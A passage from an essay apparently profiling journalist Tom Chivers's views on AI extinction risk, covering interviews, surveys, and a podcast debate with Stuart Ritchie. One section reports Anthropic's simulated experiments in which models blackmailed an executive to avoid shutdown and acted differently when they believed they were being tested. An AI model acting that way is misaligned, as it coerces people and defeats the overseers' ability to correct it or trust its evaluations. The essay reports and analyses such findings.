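She accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but her main reply is that there is nothing better to use. A government deciding whether to regulate AI is already relying on some guess about the future, and she would rather it used the guesses of thousands of informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

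That is a good argument for asking researchers, but it doesn't justify Chivers's calculation, because nobody knows whether their estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. The surveys better support his more modest claim that the danger is not "so unlikely we can ignore it". Grace says that people used to assume nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been a strong reason for everyone else to worry less. In 2023, 58 per cent of the researchers who replied put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more.

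## His columns, newsletters and interviews after the book

After 2019 Chivers kept reporting other people's numbers, but in interviews he also gave a few of his own views on the risk, without attaching probabilities to them. Searches turned up no signed pieces by him on AI risk in UnHerd or the i, where he worked before Semafor, and no newsletter of his own. Unsigned items in Flagship, the Semafor briefing, don't count as his opinion. His signed Semafor columns and *Everything Is Predictable* are the most likely places to find more of his views.

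### Malaria and Pascal's mugger

In the second half of 2020 an interviewer asked Chivers why superintelligent AI was a serious problem. He said it was "up for debate" whether it was one, but that he thought it plausible. His example was YouTube's recommendation system, which is designed to keep people clicking and, he said, steers them towards more and more radical videos. Researchers disagree about how often that happens. Still, the example suited a general audience better than evolved noughts-and-crosses programs, because people used YouTube every day.

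The interviewer also asked whether existential risk was the biggest problem facing humanity, as many rationalists believe. Chivers knew Bostrom's argument that if humanity survives, so many people could eventually live that even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction would be worth more than anything else a person could do. He thought the sums were legitimate, but they reminded him of the thought experiment Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring it back tomorrow with ten times the money in it. You refuse, so he promises a billion times the money, then a trillion. If you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is honest, then by expected value you should hand over the wallet as soon as he offers more than a billion times what is in it, which is absurd.

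Chivers sometimes wondered whether work on AI safety was the same mistake. He was glad some people did it, but he gave his own money through GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of what they achieve. He was happy for the money to go towards malaria and deworming, and doubted his donations would make any difference to a large AI research institute.

The year before, he had argued that the danger would still be 1 or 2 per cent even if researchers had exaggerated it tenfold. One per cent is ten million times one in a billion, but the two figures are consistent if the smaller one is the chance that *his donation* prevents a catastrophe. Someone could put the risk at 10 per cent and still buy mosquito nets if he thought another few hundred pounds would not change it.

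In the same conversation, Chivers said he was flattered when somebody once told him he never seemed to reach a conclusion. That may be the simplest explanation for why he didn't give a p(doom). He also said that when he disagreed with Paul Crowley or Anna Salamon, his first reaction was that he was probably wrong. He had met both of them through the rationalists, which is relevant when he describes which people he takes seriously.

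### Double ones

Leslie published his interview with Chivers on 1 April 2023, in the week that about a thousand people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He first asked whether the media overrated or underrated the threat. Chivers said that it tended to get sidelined, because some people thought of the Terminator and stopped listening, while others suspected technology companies of raising the subject to distract from biased algorithms and their own wealth. He thought it "unfortunate" that so much of the coverage was of the "lol tech bros" type. He added that algorithmic bias was a real problem too, although he thought a biased algorithm was easier to correct than a biased person.

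Leslie then asked for the range of expert views, and Chivers started with Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about AI progress who had nevertheless signed the letter. According to Chivers, Marcus had said that *if* there was a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, it deserved attention. A few sentences later Chivers summed him up as a sceptic who "thinks 1%", dropping the "if". Chivers's own "1 or 2 per cent" is easy to misquote in the same way.

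Scott Alexander put the risk of AI catastrophe at 33 per cent and considered himself more optimistic than most of the people he talked to. Yudkowsky had written that humanity had already lost. After giving the survey figures for AI researchers, Chivers said that "a lot of people who I take seriously on this" saw a realistic chance of things going really badly wrong, at least as likely as rolling double ones (1 in 36, or about 2.8 per cent).

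That is as close as he came to giving a number of his own, but he was reporting other people's estimates. His choice of whose opinions to count reveals something about his own, though he did not say that he agreed with them. He reached the "1 or 2 per cent" of 2019 by dividing the researchers' answer by ten, while the 2.8 per cent of 2023 is an undiscounted minimum for what many people believed, so the rise does not mean that he had become more worried. He also told Leslie that researchers gave a similar or greater chance to AI going wonderfully well.

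Chivers began his discussion of timelines by warning that even great experts could be "miles off". The physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from the atom "moonshine", and by his account Leo Szilárd worked out the principle of a reactor the next day. Chivers then reported that researchers' dates for AGI had moved closer since ChatGPT appeared and that they were now "talking about 20 or 30 years from now", which would be 2043 to 2053. Six months later, a large survey by Grace and her colleagues gave 2047, so he had judged researchers' views well. He said that some people still expected AGI never to arrive and others thought it could be five years away. He had also heard rumours that people at OpenAI expected GPT-5 to achieve it, but he gave them little weight because people always get over-excited about their own work.

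He ended with a joke by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who said that machines would be as clever as humans in 5 to 500 years. "But these days it feels closer to 5 than 500," Chivers added. This was his own view, but it is vague. Read literally, it covers anything under about 250 years. If he was thinking in multiples, the halfway point is 50 years (ten times 5 and a tenth of 500), and he meant that AGI would probably arrive before the 2070s. He probably meant sooner than either, but a listener can't tell how much sooner.

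### AI and climate change

Chivers was more definite when Leslie suggested that AI was a bigger existential threat than climate change and that people wrongly paid more attention to climate change. "I think that's right," he said.

As he understood the mainstream science, climate change would bring new droughts and floods and make the world much worse than it would otherwise have been, but people would go on getting richer and producing more food. He expected the median person in 2100 to be better off than the median person in 2000. He thought it very unlikely that the mainstream was wrong and runaway warming would boil the oceans, but he thought people should pay attention to the possibility. He didn't expect nuclear war to kill everyone either. Even the worst scenarios would leave survivors, though they would be much worse off for the first 50 or 100 years. But an AI could "hunt out survivors",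 and an engineered pandemic could also kill everyone.

So by April 2023 he was willing to rank AI above climate change and nuclear war as a threat to humanity's existence. But a ranking doesn't give a probability. To use invented figures, someone who put the chance of extinction at one in 100,000 from climate change and one in 10,000 from AI could agree with Leslie and still be far less worried than the superforecasters.

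His reasons also support the climate half of the comparison better than the AI half. He forecast that climate change would probably leave most people alive. For AI, he described what a hostile or indifferent system *could* do, without saying how likely anyone was to build one. The ability to hunt out survivors makes a disaster more complete once it has started, but doesn't affect whether it starts. To argue that one might start, he relied on the argument about badly chosen goals and on the surveys.

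Leslie reserved the rest of the conversation for paying subscribers. In it they discuss whether a rule against harming humans would work, why nobody could simply switch the AI off, what governments should do, and the reasons to think everything will turn out well. At the end Leslie asks Chivers how he feels about his own future and his family's. The free half therefore contains most of the case for worry and little of the case against it, and shouldn't be taken as Chivers's overall view.

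### Stuart Ritchie plays the sceptic

Since 2023 Chivers has presented The Studies Show, a weekly podcast, with Stuart Ritchie, a Scottish psychologist who wrote a book about fraud, bias and hype in research. They usually take a disputed scientific claim and go through the studies behind it. In *Episode 11*, released on 19 September 2023, Ritchie instead played a sceptic about the AI apocalypse and spent over an hour questioning Chivers on the arguments.

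Ritchie now works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had joined by January 2024, less than four months after the debate. His job has little bearing on that episode, since he was arguing against the danger as an exercise, but it would be more relevant if he and Chivers discussed AI risk again.

The show notes link to three sources for the worried side: Chivers's book, the paper about evolved programs, and Grace's survey of researchers. For the sceptics, they link to a post by the journalist Timothy B. Lee on why he isn't worried about existential risk, and to two Nature editorials, one arguing that AI had not yet helped chemistry much and the other that fear of doomsday was a distraction. Chivers's evidence had hardly changed since the 2019 Irish Times article, which also relied on odd results from evolved programs and on a survey.

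One listener, who had mostly thought the fear of AI was overblown science fiction, commented on The Studies Show's site that the episode made the concerns tangible. Others criticized Chivers much more harshly than the reviewers of his book had.

The angriest complaint was about timelines. The listener asked why anyone should trust an industry that had promised to make truck drivers obsolete by now. He said its members had a strong interest in exaggerating, and he thought the presenters had been "extremely credulous" about them. This is a good objection to any date that comes from a company. Chivers had admitted to Leslie that forecasts were often bad, but his example was Rutherford, who expected too little. He also needed an example of the opposite error, such as self-driving cars.

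The objection has weakened since then. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so the promise was more late than false. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on mathematics and other AI benchmarks. Not everyone who worries has something to sell, either. Marcus, for example, had spent years telling people that AI was overhyped. If AGI comes decades later than the industry expects, there is more time to prepare, but a badly chosen goal would be just as dangerous.

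Another listener compared the argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that you should believe in God, however unlikely he is, because the possible reward is infinite. The listener said Chivers and Ritchie would never accept this reasoning about breastfeeding or placebos. They would object if somebody said there was no reliable evidence for a treatment but that people should use it anyway as a precaution, and the listener asked why AI was different.

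Chivers had raised much the same worry in 2020. The usual answer is that Pascal's reasoning goes wrong when the probabilities are minute, and 2.8 per cent isn't minute. People insure their houses against smaller risks. But this answer works only if the 2.8 per cent means something, which the listener doubted. Researchers can collect more data on breastfeeding, whereas nobody can study extinction after it has happened. That is a reason to act on weaker evidence than usual, but people still need some evidence, or they would have to act on every frightening story about the future.

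The longest comment, from a podcast listener, challenged the survey figures. He imagined a poll in 1798 in which 10 per cent of scientists and economists agreed with Thomas Malthus that population would outrun the food supply, and said they would simply have been wrong. He also doubted that an expert who thinks a risk is small can tell one chance in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand. He was objecting to a common argument, which Chivers also makes, that AI is worth worrying about even if the experts are out by a factor of ten.

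The writer's list of failed alarms, which also included peak oil and the millennium bug, is less persuasive. Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but if one had come true, nobody would be here to discuss it. The record is a fair reason to distrust people who predict famine or economic collapse, but it can't show much about extinction.

### Smaller harms first

The same listener wrote that climate scientists persuaded doubters partly because gradual warming brought gradual harm, as they had predicted. If superintelligent AI would be so awful, he argued, then "not-quite-superintelligent AI should be pretty bad too". Yet hundreds of millions of people were using the new systems, and he knew of "zero real world harms" apart from the occasional chatbot conversation that went wrong.

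Experiments have since partly answered his question. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several companies in simulated jobs at fictional firms, giving them harmless business goals and the ability to send emails. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair, some after writing in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical.

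This is much better evidence for Chivers's argument than anything he had in 2019. He had said that a machine might well understand that nobody wanted what it was doing and do it anyway, and some of these models behaved roughly that way. They also acted to avoid being switched off, like his imagined chess program.

But these were simulations, and Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals. The company said at the time that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. Such an experiment can't show that damage grows steadily with capability, as the comparison with the climate requires. It may also understate the danger, because Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it said it believed the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent of those where it said it was being tested.

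Early warnings of this kind are a problem for the part of the book where Chivers relied on Bostrom's view that AI could pass human level in hours or days. The listener had expected the reply that AI might become dangerous too fast for smaller harms to come first, and he complained that nobody could disprove it. If small failures do come first, people have some chance to learn from them, and the case for alarm depends less on a sudden jump and more on whether anyone acts on the warnings.

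### After 2023

Chivers and Ritchie seem to have rarely, if ever, returned to AI risk. Fourteen of the episodes from April to early September 2024 listed in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Science Fictions* cover subjects such as peanut allergy, vitamin D and lead poisoning, and none of them is about AI. The podcast has released about 140 episodes, so one of the others may be about AI.

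In September 2025 the podcast took the title of Ritchie's book, *Science Fictions*, and became part of the magazine Works in Progress, which had sponsored it. Chivers told listeners that nothing would change from their point of view. That same month Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its argument. It was an obvious subject for Chivers after *The AI Does Not Hate You*, but the podcast's episodes that month were about fraudulent journal articles, dark matter, brain training and the decline of insects. Searches turn up no review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book under Chivers's name.

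From mid-November 2025 to 12 May 2026, Chivers and Ritchie covered topics in *Science Fictions* including power posing, electroconvulsive therapy and the supposed conversations of trees. They came closest to AI in a Christmas episode, part of which was about the large number of low-quality AI-written papers and letters reaching scientific journals. This is a small harm and has little to do with extinction.

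AI risk reached the front pages on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that AI researchers had publicly acknowledged a "non-zero chance" that AI would kill off humanity within ten years. That is a weaker claim than Chivers's 2019 verdict, because "non-zero" includes even the smallest probability. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic wrote more bluntly, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Chivers had expressed a similar view three years earlier, when he ranked AI above climate change and nuclear weapons. Searches found no signed comment from him on the September debate. If he discusses it on the podcast, it will be with a co-host who works for Anthropic.
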